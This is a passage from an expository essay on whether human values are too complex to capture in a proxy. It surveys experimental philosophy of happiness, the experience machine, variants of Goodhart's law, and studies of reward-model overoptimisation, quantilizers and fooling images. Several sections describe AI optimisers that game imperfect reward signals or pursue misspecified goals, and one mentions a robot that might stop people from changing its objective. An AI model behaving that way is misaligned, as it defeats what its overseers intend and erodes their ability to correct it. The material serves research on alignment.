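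The photograph and split-brain cases show that people misreport their reasons, but those reasons could still be simple. One feature of a face might decide every choice without the chooser knowing it. The neuroscience that Muehlhauser and Helm reviewed bears more directly on complexity. In those studies, the brain appears to value an object by combining values for several of its properties, measured against a shifting reference point, and habit competes with deliberate planning. But Muehlhauser and Helm also thought that the planning system might contain something more consistent, and that people's values might become simpler on reflection. The thesis could then be true of what people want now but not of what they would want if better informed.

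### Categories with moving edges

A gardener calls a plant a weed if she does not want it where it is. She can't identify weeds from botany alone, and a poppy stops being one when she changes her plans for the bed. Yudkowsky calls a concept an *unnatural category* if its boundary depends in this way on what people value, and he argued that "smile" is one. Somebody classifying artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is only paint. The same person would not count a painted smile when deciding what to fill the world with.

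Yudkowsky's other example is Terri Schiavo, a Florida woman who suffered severe brain damage in 1990. She could breathe unaided but needed a feeding tube, and her husband and parents fought in court for years over whether doctors should remove it. She died in 2005 after doctors removed the tube. Yudkowsky argued that nobody could tell from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether removing it was murder. Nobody survived for years in her condition then, so people could sort the living from the dead without weighing the considerations her case raised.

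In *Terri Schiavo*, Robert George describes the main disagreement over such cases. Some people hold that every human life has equal worth, whatever its condition. Others distinguish biological life from the life of a person, and value only the second. Both groups could agree that Schiavo's body was alive, so they disagreed about where the life that matters ends. Somebody who already believed in equal worth could apply that view to her without any new moral thinking. The older cases therefore offered more guidance than Yudkowsky suggested. They fitted both views, because biological and personal life had nearly always ended together.

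### Is there any pattern to find?

In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), the philosopher John McDowell made a stronger claim about words such as "kind" and "courageous". He argued that an outsider who doesn't understand why a community cares about kindness could record every physical and psychological fact about the acts its members call kind and still fail to predict which act they will call kind next. His reason was that kind acts need not share anything that those facts alone could capture. Philosophers call such a concept *shapeless* in non-evaluative terms.

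Jonathan Dancy reached a related view by considering how reasons change with context. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to him, but it may be no reason at all if you learn that he stole it from a library. Dancy doubted that any set of principles could cover all such changes.

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn "kind" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree when they apply it to new acts. Two acts that are alike in every non-evaluative respect must also be equally kind. The three argued that if kind acts had no non-evaluative pattern, nobody could have learned from examples which new acts to call kind, so there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

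A defender of McDowell can answer that learners come to recognise an evaluative similarity by coming to care about what the community cares about. This explains why the outsider fails. But the learner's brain still responds to acts through ordinary facts about them, so the answer does not show that those facts lack a pattern. The complexity thesis partly agrees with both sides. If a finite brain produces the verdicts, a finite description of them exists, as Jackson, Pettit and Smith would expect. But if that description is very long, it would hardly help McDowell's outsider, because he could not tell a very long pattern from no pattern using a few hundred examples.

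### Who counts as happy?

Psychologists can test whether people's use of a familiar word depends on a value judgement. In *The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)*, Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe (2011) told participants about a woman called Maria who enjoys her days and would not want to live differently. Some were told that she was caring and had close friends, and others that she was vapid, had no real friends and wanted only parties and status. People were more willing to call the caring Maria happy. When Maria was instead described as feeling terrible, the kind of life she led made no significant difference to whether people called her unhappy.

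*True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017) tested in several ways whether readers simply suspected that the vapid Maria was secretly miserable. The researchers described characters who had many pleasant emotions, few unpleasant ones and high satisfaction with their lives, and excluded participants who did not accept the description. On a seven-point scale, agreement that the character was happy averaged 6.34 for morally good lives and 5.44 for bad ones. Academics who studied happiness showed no detectable difference from other participants. In another study, with 203 people, agreement that a character "is happy" fell from 6.59 to 5.87 when the life was bad, while agreement that the character "feels good" barely changed, from 6.60 to 6.57.

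Their last study, with 400 people, compared moral failings with misfortunes such as poverty or a terrible job. Some participants learned that the characters felt good and were satisfied, and others learned nothing about the characters' feelings. Participants rated how much they agreed that the characters were happy, from 1 to 7, and the table gives the averages.

| The characters' lives | Feelings not described | Good feelings described |
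|---|---|---|
| Morally good | 4.65 | 6.29 |
| Morally bad | 2.20 | 4.93 |
| Fortunate | 5.76 | 6.49 |
| Unfortunate | 2.57 | 6.20 |

Once readers knew that the characters felt good, misfortune no longer made a significant difference, but a gap of 1.36 points remained between the morally good and bad lives. Phillips and colleagues concluded that morality is one of the criteria people use to judge happiness itself.

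One of their own results does not fit this well. Among 201 people, agreement that a character was happy averaged 5.74 for a violent white supremacist and 5.23 for a shallow liar. They suggested that the relevant value might be a sense of meaning, which the supremacist could have more of. *The Good in Happiness* (Phillips, Nyholm and Liao, 2014) had earlier proposed that happiness consists in feeling good when one ought to. That does not explain the result either, since feeling good is less appropriate for the supremacist than for the liar.

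In *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) re-examined the participants in the first 2017 study who had rated both a good and a bad character. They found that 67 per cent had given the two the same happiness score, so the whole difference between the averages came from a minority. These participants often wrote that the bad character must be ill, self-deceived or, in one story, an alcoholic. They had accepted the stated feelings on the questionnaire but then seem to have disbelieved them.

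Kneer and Haybron then ran their own experiment, with rules fixed in advance. They chose wrongdoers whose societies approved of their actions, so that readers would have less reason to imagine them as troubled. Some of the 164 participants compared a cheerful slave owner with a cheerful doctor, and the others compared a warrior who tortured captives with a merciful trader. The moral effect appeared again but was small, at about a third of a standard deviation. The wicked characters still averaged close to 6 out of 7 for happiness. About four in five people rated both characters equally happy, and when asked directly, a similar share said that by "happy" they mean only a state of mind.

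This reproduces the effect but undermines the claim that most people's concept of happiness has morality built into it. Research described by the Cognitive Science Society also counts against that claim, because it suggests that Americans connect happiness with inner harmony but believe a bad person can sometimes have inner harmony too.

People seem to draw on values other than feeling happy when they judge how well someone's life is going. Dan Haybron told people about a man who believes everything in his life is going well when it is going catastrophically. *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009) reports that participants said the man was happy but did not have well-being. In *The Folk Concept(s) of Happiness*, Haybron called his methods primitive, so the result needs better support. If it holds up, ordinary speakers use "happy" for the feeling and judge by other standards whether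 that feeling is enough for well-being.

### A true scientist

People often apply such standards when they use the word "true". Joshua Knobe, Sandeep Prasada and George Newman (2013) studied what they called *dual character concepts*, which have two separate criteria. Phillips and colleagues illustrate the idea with a physics professor who runs experiments and develops theories but has no interest in the truth. People say that she is clearly a scientist in one sense but, in a deeper sense, not truly a scientist at all. They give the opposite answers about a curious child with no training. Knobe, Prasada and Newman found the same pattern for "friend", "soldier", "poem" and "love".

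The professor closely resembles a superficial instance, because she has every outward feature of a scientist but lacks what people value in one. But the complexity thesis requires far more than two criteria. Kneer and Haybron also caution that moral feelings can easily bias how people apply a descriptive word, so answers influenced by those feelings may not show what the concept contains. That worry is weaker for the professor, because she has done nothing immoral.

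### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains the best-known test of whether felt happiness is enough. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. If people cared only about how their lives feel from the inside, they should want to plug in. Nozick expected them to refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine gives them only the experience of doing so.

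Most people refuse to plug in, though attachment to reality may not be the only reason. Plugging in means leaving the life you have, and people tend to prefer what they already have (*status quo bias*). To test this, Felipe De Brigard reversed the story in 2010. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been living in such a machine, and to choose whether to leave it. When he told them nothing about the life outside, they divided roughly evenly. When he told them that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, nearly nine in ten chose to stay. When he offered them a life as a wealthy artist in Monaco, only about half chose to leave.

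Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove status quo bias by asking about a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, so that neither was the status quo. The stranger had enjoyed the machine half far more. A little over half of the people who read this version thought the machine would be better for him, whereas more than four in five of Weijers's participants refused Nozick's original offer.

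Status quo bias therefore explains much of the usual refusal, but probably not all of it. If only felt experience mattered, almost everybody should have chosen the machine for the stranger. Some who chose reality may have doubted that the machine would work as described. Others presumably thought that a real life is worth some lost pleasure, and people probably differ in how much, since the choices were evenly divided.

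Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. If they are right and pleasure has a short description, the complexity thesis is false as a claim about what is valuable. Hedonists can also explain why people resist this conclusion. Somebody who cares about friends and truth for their own sake usually ends up happier than somebody who pursues pleasure directly, so people have good reason to acquire these attachments. The attachments then persist in imaginary cases where they bring no pleasure.

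Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will enforce one moral theory throughout the universe. If the theory is that pleasure should be maximised, the genie fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience for ever. Most readers recoil, and Muehlhauser and Helm take this as a sign that we value more than pleasure. A hedonist can agree that people value other things and still deny that their reaction is evidence about what is good, since people have been confidently wrong about value before.

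A hedonist would still have to tell the genie what pleasure is. Neuroscientists whom Muehlhauser and Helm cite describe it as a "gloss" that certain brain regions add to sensations. Given that definition, the genie could leave everybody lying motionless on the ground with the gloss at its maximum, which a strict hedonist might accept. If she instead defined pleasure as any signal that works as a reward, the genie could build trillions of tiny devices that each hold such a signal at its maximum. She would reject those devices unless they felt something, and nobody yet knows how to specify that condition.

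## When does optimising a proxy harder make the result worse?

A proxy can omit much of what people value and still be useful. Hiring the candidate with the best references usually works better than hiring at random, although references are a poor measure of talent. The smiling-faces argument depends on the stronger claim that pushing a score higher eventually makes the result worse. Mathematicians can show that this happens under some conditions but not others, and researchers have measured it in language models.

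### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four reasons why somebody who pursues a proxy may miss the goal, all of which apply when smiles are the proxy and happiness is the goal.

The *regressional* variant occurs whenever the proxy is imperfectly correlated with what we value. Some people smile a lot because they are happy, others from habit or because their job requires it. If you pick the person with the widest smile out of a thousand, she will probably be happier than average but less happy than her smile suggests, because you have also selected for the other causes of smiling.

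In the *extremal* variant, the search moves outside the range where the proxy and the goal were correlated. Party guests with wider smiles may be happier, but the widest grin in a hospital may belong to a patient with tetanus, which can lock the facial muscles. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because the relationship between proxy and goal can change sharply.

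The *causal* variant concerns interventions. Happiness causes smiles, so producing smiles in some other way does not necessarily produce happiness. If an airline orders its cabin crew to smile, they will smile but may be no happier.

In the *adversarial* variant, someone with other aims games the proxy. For example, if a shop scores its staff on smiling, an employee who wants the bonus can learn to smile whenever the camera is on him.

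Yudkowsky's two best-known examples illustrate different variants. Molecular smiley faces are an extremal failure, because no such objects existed when people observed that smiles go with happiness. Wiring people's faces into permanent smiles is a causal failure, because it produces smiles without the happiness that normally causes them.

### Choosing the best of n

The simplest way to optimise is *best-of-n* selection, which produces n candidates, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the candidate's true value plus an independent error, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). Because true value and error have the same spread, each makes up half of a high score on average.

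The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an expected score of about 2.2 and an expected true value of about 1.1. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. A perfect judge choosing among the same 1,000 would pick a candidate with an expected true value of about 3.2. The expected score is twice the expected true value in both cases, but choosing from more candidates still raises the expected true value.

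In the second case, the error has a heavy tail. Every error is at least 1, and the chance that it exceeds x is x^-2, so one in a hundred exceeds 10 and one in a million exceeds 1,000. The table compares the winner's expected true value in the two cases.

| Candidates | Normal error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

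Among a million candidates, the largest error is about 1,000 and the largest true value is about 5. The candidate with the highest proxy score is almost certainly the one with the largest error, and its true value is on average no better than a random candidate's. When errors are heavy-tailed, selecting harder helps at first but eventually undoes the benefit.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved general versions of both results. They considered an optimiser that accepts any output whose score passes a threshold, and asked what happens to the true value as the threshold rises. Expected true value falls back to the average for unselected outputs under three conditions:

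- The error and the true value are independent.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed. When two such errors add up to a very large total, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it.
- Extreme true values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors.

The x^-2 example meets all three conditions. If the error's tail is instead as light as a normal distribution's, the error is independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then the expected true value rises without limit as optimisation increases.

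Real quality often has a ceiling, such as a fully correct answer. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analysed best-of-n selection for that case in *Whether or Where?*. With independent normal errors, the selected answer's true value keeps approaching the ceiling as n grows. With errors whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off below the ceiling, and with heavy-tailed errors it returns to the average.

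In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, engineers train a generator to get high scores from a reward model. They usually also penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour, and Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in this safeguard. Engineers measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, averaged over the trained generator's outputs. An unchanged generator scores zero, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

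Heavy tails can defeat this safeguard. In the x^-2 example, the original generator makes an error above a million once in 10^12 outputs. Suppose training raises that to once in 100,000. The average score goes up by about 20, but nearly all the outputs are the same as before, so the divergence is only about 0.00015 nats and the average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues proved that whenever scores are heavy-tailed, a generator can have an average score as high as you like with a divergence as small as you like.

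Training might not find such a generator, and they thought it more likely that score and divergence would grow together. They also found no clear sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They searched for text with extreme scores, and using the best text they found in 1 per cent of outputs would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 while adding more than 13 nats of divergence. But the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts, and later reward models may have different errors.

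### Errors that depend on the true value

Light tails guarantee improvement only if the error is also independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues gave an example where it isn't, in which true value follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with true values between -1 and 1 get normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, while all other outputs are scored without error. The errors have no bias and no heavy tail.

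With a threshold of 10, an exceptional output passes only if its true value reaches 10, which happens about once in 10^23 outputs. A mediocre output passes if its error is 9 or a little more, which happens a few times in a million, so nearly all the outputs that pass are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected true value at zero, but it should be 1, because the best mediocre outputs need the smallest errors to pass. Either way, the expected true value has a ceiling, which it would not have if the errors were independent and normal.

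Optimising a proxy harder can give a worse result than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues showed that if a proxy's errors are normally distributed and their spread is greatest at one true value, selecting only the very highest scores yields candidates with that true value, even if it is far below average. In their simulations, one proxy that failed in this way still ranked candidates with 83 per cent accuracy. A smile recogniser could have such errors if its scores were reliable for human faces but erratic for strange objects with no value.

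Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, also dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. They constructed a case in which large heavy-tailed errors occur mostly when the goal is poorly met, so that maximising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. But when goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps improving as the proxy increases, even if the two are dependent. This holds even though the correlation between proxy and goal disappears among the top scorers.

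### Values the proxy leaves out

A proxy can also omit something people value, even if it is accurate about everything it includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The person gives a robot an objective that includes only some of these attributes. Because resources are limited, the robot eventually has to lower one attribute to raise another.

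Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective is at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to increase an attribute in its objective, so it would not have settled yet.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can total at most 100. Suppose that none can fall below zero, that revenue and quality start at 1, and that diversity and well-being start at 7. Utility then starts at 16.

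If a robot that maximises revenue plus quality shifts resources evenly, utility first rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. But revenue plus quality can still increase, so the robot continues until those two are both about 7.1 and the other two attributes are zero. By then, utility has fallen to about 14, which is lower than at the start.

The fall from 16 to 14 is small because the attributes cannot go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem, which allows unlimited loss, requires that some attribute the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, and that pushing the world far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second condition typically holds when each further gain is worth less or costs more. The model also assumes that the objective never changes, that the robot optimises it completely and that resources can always move from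 one attribute to another. That last assumption fails as long as a machine can get smiles only from living people, because it has to keep them alive.

Two remedies also follow from the model. The person gains if the robot leaves the unmentioned attributes unchanged, but then it has to protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can keep updating the objective to cover whatever now matters most. This works only if the robot doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its objective. In criticising Hibbard's revised design, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not give people time to react.

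### The measured curve

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the true value. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

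They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence. For best-of-n selection, they calculated the divergence as log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats when n is 1,000. This formula gives an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the exact divergence can level off as n grows, and it must do so when a generator can produce only a few distinct answers.

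The gain in gold score, R, followed a different formula for each method:

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β how quickly it shrinks. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain lasts until d is about 2.7 times as large. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

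Larger reward models gave higher peaks in the gold score and slower declines afterwards. In reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. More comparison data also helped, although models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Increasing the language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters had little effect on where the gold score peaked.

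The smooth curve is an average over many questions, and results for a single question can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer out of 10 was a sponge. Out of 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower. Out of 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored even higher than the sponge. The gold model is evidently also a proxy, and Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment could not capture the gap between its labels and what people really want.

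They attributed the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since the gold score would rise for ever if the errors were independent and normal. Extremal Goodhart would occur if, for instance, a reward model learned from ordinary answers that longer is better and then applied that rule to absurdly long ones. Kwa and colleagues found light tails, so they suspected that the error depends on the true value. The two explanations are compatible, because a reward model that overrates absurdly long answers makes its largest errors on bad answers.

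### What later work changed

The pattern also appears in systems without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a generator directly on comparisons, when GPT-4's judgements stand in for the gold score. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes overoptimisation as persisting across training methods and best-of-n selection.

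But optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make results improve and then worsen. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true score. Every proxy score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so selecting harder does no harm. Other proxies can make results worse from the start.

Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the result. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. Once K passes about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. The theory therefore puts an upper limit on the height of the peak but does not predict the fall after it.

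Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in peak gain when the labels were free of noise, and about 95 per cent when they were noisy. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well. Under either formula, peak gain grows slowly with more data. Going from 3,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about a quarter. The researchers tested best-of-n selection and a mathematical stand-in for reinforcement learning, but did not train a generator or consult people.

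Gui and colleagues tested best-of-n selection using answers that could be marked right or wrong. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, they found few cases where failures among the top-scoring answers meant that selecting from more candidates made the result worse, and all of these were in code generation. This suggests that moderate best-of-n selection is usually safe with ordinary reward models. But each question had only 32 answers, and a fault among the top millionth of answers would hardly affect selection until n approached a million. They therefore warn against assuming that results will keep improving beyond the number of candidates tested. The same caution applies to Hibbard's hope for an accurate recogniser.

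### Slightly wrong goals

Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile goes further than any of these measurements, because it means that a slightly wrong goal could lead to a nearly worthless future. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for a formal argument for this claim, and the closest he found was extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong goal matches the right one over familiar outcomes, but the match may fail in the far larger space that a powerful optimiser searches. If it fails completely, the outcome that scores best on the wrong goal should be worth no more than a random arrangement of matter.

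Carlsmith notes that this argument is not conclusive, because it does not explain when and why the agreement breaks down. He does not try to settle whether value is fragile. But he observes that the argument sets no minimum size for the difference between goals, so it would also apply to differences between people. For example, two utilitarians with slightly different definitions of pleasure might each find the other's ideal universe almost worthless. Carlsmith expects many people's values to lead to something much better than that. If he is right, some differences in values do not ruin the outcome, even under extreme optimisation.

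Suppose the robot's objective in the recommender example includes all four attributes but gives revenue 10 per cent too much weight and well-being 10 per cent too little. However hard the robot optimises, it ends with a utility of about 19.95 out of a possible 20. Leaving out diversity and well-being altogether lowered utility by about 6. The loss from the wrong weights is small because each attribute gets harder to increase as it rises, so putting everything into revenue is inefficient. Carlsmith cites a related point by Katja Grace about Yudkowsky's own examples, that removing boredom or consciousness entirely is a particular kind of "slightly different". Small errors of weight may therefore be much less dangerous than omissions, at least where returns diminish.

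### Optimising less

If the true value peaks and then falls, people can also stop optimising early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect in their experiments as stopping training earlier, and did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence.

In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a more general design, the *quantilizer*. It starts from a set of ordinary actions, each with its usual probability, ranks them by the proxy, and draws at random from the top fraction q instead of taking the best. A quantilizer that ranks actions by how many smiles they produce might start from what human entertainers do and draw from the top hundredth. It could never select building molecular smiley faces, because entertainers never do that.

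Drawing only from the top fraction q makes any action at most 1/q times as likely as before. So if harm is measured so that it is never negative, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of acting in the ordinary way. With q = 0.01, a disaster that happens once in a million ordinary actions would happen at most once in 10,000. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance which actions are disastrous. Best-of-n selection has a similar limit, since it makes any output at most n times as likely.

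The guarantee limits expected harm but does little to ensure benefit. With the heavy-tailed errors in the worked example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would get an expected true value of only about 0.2, less than the best of 10 candidates. A quantilizer's safety also depends on the ordinary behaviour it starts from. If one entertainer in fifty does something harmful for a laugh, a limit of 100 times that risk gives no protection, because it is above 100%. A larger q is safer but gives up more of the benefit, and choosing q well requires some idea of how often ordinary actions go badly wrong.

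## What comes out when a model's own score is maximised?

Best-of-n selection chooses only among outputs that a generator has produced. A more direct test of the smiling-faces argument is to search all possible inputs for the one a model scores highest. Nate Soares, an AI alignment researcher, has called the image that a face recogniser scores highest the "maximally facelike image", and it may look nothing like a typical face. Researchers have run such searches on image classifiers, reward models and language models, and biologists have done something similar with animals.

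### Climbing the score

The usual method is *gradient ascent*. A researcher gives a classifier an image of random noise and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. She then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score and repeats the process, often hundreds of times. Each step replaces the image x with x + η∇s(x), where s is the score, ∇s(x) (the *gradient*) lists the effect of each pixel, and η sets the step size.

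The changes can be too small to see and still have a large effect, because they add up. Suppose a recogniser's score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a small photograph, and every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing each value by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score will raise it by about 1.5 in total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.004. Real networks are more complicated, but they often behave much like a weighted sum when the input changes only slightly.

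### Static that counts as a starfish

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran the search on a network that classified handwritten digits and on AlexNet, which sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. They hoped to get recognisable pictures, but gradient ascent produced mostly unrecognisable images that AlexNet classified with 99.99 per cent confidence.

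They also tried artificial evolution, which changes images at random and keeps those with the highest scores. When they evolved individual pixels, the digit network was 99.99 per cent confident in images of static within 50 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool this way. After 20,000 generations its median confidence was about 22 per cent, although it had reached 99 per cent for 45 categories. With a second version of the program, which favoured symmetry and repetition, AlexNet's median confidence reached 88 per cent in 5,000 generations.

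The patterned images often contained features of their target categories. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one feature over and over, and removing some of the copies often lowered the model's confidence slightly. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the search needs to produce only the features that distinguish a category from the others, not the whole object. The program could have drawn whole objects. On Picbreeder, a website where people chose which images survived, the same kind of program had produced pictures that both people and AlexNet could recognise.

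AlexNet's confidence scores had to add up to 100 per cent across its 1,000 categories, with no option for "none of these". A score of 99.99 per cent for "starfish" therefore means that the image looked far more like a starfish than like anything else on the list, but it may still have looked very little like one.

An obvious remedy is to train the network on its mistakes, as somebody might add drawings of molecular smiley faces to Hibbard's training set. Nguyen and colleagues put fooling images into a new category and retrained the digit network, but the evolutionary algorithm was still producing new images that fooled it after 15 rounds. Retraining worked better on AlexNet, whose median confidence in fooling images fell from 88 to 12 per cent. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures in the category for fooling images. It had apparently learned to recognise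 the style of the image-generating program, so its resistance might not extend to images made in another way.

Using the average confidence of three different networks as the score didn't prevent the problem either. Evolution still found images that scored at least 90 per cent in 231 of the 1,000 categories.

Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation was that a classifier learns how likely each category is for a given image, but not how likely the image itself is. It divides the space of all images into categories, and the region it assigns to starfish can be vastly larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish. They suggested that a model that also estimated how probable an image was could discount its confidence when an image was very improbable.

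### Dumbbells with arms

In June 2015 three Google engineers, Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka, published images from a related search. They reported that the plain search did not work very well, so they also required neighbouring pixels to be similar, as they are in photographs. The resulting images included recognisable bananas, ants and starfish. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The network had probably seen few dumbbells without someone lifting them, so it had not learned that the arm was not part of the object. This failure is milder than producing static, and closer to the one in the tank story.

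Their best-known technique, DeepDream, starts from an ordinary photograph and changes it to strengthen whatever a chosen layer of the network already responds to. If a cloud looks slightly like a bird, each round makes it look more like one. Animals appeared everywhere because the network had trained on many pictures of them. The results are therefore little help in working out how a network defines any one category, but they showed many people that a classifier contains enough visual detail to produce pictures.

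### Maxima that people recognise

Later work showed that a classifier's high-scoring images can look right if researchers change either the classifier or the search. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues changed the classifier in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) by using *adversarial training*. This method repeatedly finds the small alteration to a training photograph that most misleads the network, then trains the network to classify the altered photograph correctly. This makes the network rely less on faint patterns that people cannot see.

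To draw a dog, Santurkar and colleagues began with a blurry random image that had roughly the colours and layout of dog photographs, and changed it to raise the "dog" score. The results were recognisable dogs. On one automatic measure, their images scored higher than those of BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. But that measure gives higher scores to images that another classifier labels confidently, and the researchers acknowledged that this favoured their method. BigGAN did much better on a measure that compares a set of images with real photographs.

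*Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) changed the search method but not the model. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image matches a caption. Changing pixels directly to match a caption such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland" produces noise. Fort and Whitaker instead built each image as the sum of many layers, from a single block of colour up to a full grid of 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers at once. Changing a coarse layer affects a large area of the image, so the search can no longer succeed through fine noise alone.

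At every step, the method also scored 32 copies of the image, each shifted and with random noise added, so a pattern that worked only in one exact position gained little. It averaged the results from three versions of CLIP, though one turned out to be enough. After 100 steps, it produced coherent images of volcanoes and winter streets. With the shifts, noise and several models but without the layers, the images had some structure but little coherence.

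CLIP gives a good score to a superficial instance, such as an image that contains the caption's words in writing, much as a network in the HappyFaces test could read "HAPPY" instead of looking at the face. Fort and Whitaker prevented this by subtracting a fraction of each image's score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They also discouraged "multiple exposure", to stop several pictures from overlapping in one image.

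These results weaken the pessimistic reading of fooling images. None of the additions describes a volcano or a dog, so most of what makes the pictures recognisable must come from the models. Fort and Whitaker argue that many images match any given caption, some natural and others resembling noise, and that a plain search usually finds the noisy kind. But the score does not reliably favour the natural images. Nguyen and colleagues found that smoothing an image made it more recognisable and slightly lowered its score. People added a preference for natural images by deciding that small changes should not matter and that written captions do not count, which they could do because they could see when a picture had gone wrong.

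### The best word in the vocabulary

Reward models are a closer match for Hibbard's recogniser than these image models are. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) found the exact maximum for very short answers by having ten open reward models score every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A *token* is a word or fragment of text that a language model handles as a unit. Each model had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, including pieces of computer code, emoji and words in many languages.

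Searching a model's whole vocabulary for the highest-scoring answers produced mostly sensible words rather than gibberish, at least when the answer was one token long. For a model with two billion parameters, high-scoring answers included "LOVE", "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" and "sonder", which means the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. For a three-billion-parameter model from the same developer, "freedom" scored highest, and "LIFE", "CONNECTION" and "imagination" were near the top.

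The lowest-scoring answers were more troubling. The smaller model's were mostly slurs and words for violence, but also included "blacks". The larger model gave its lowest scores to fragments of code and to "homosexuals", which ranked second from the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear disproportionately in the training answers that human raters rejected, so the models learned to penalise the names themselves. The raters probably wanted to discourage abuse. If so, models meant to represent human values made the same mistake as the tank detector, learning a feature that happened to accompany the intended one in the training data.

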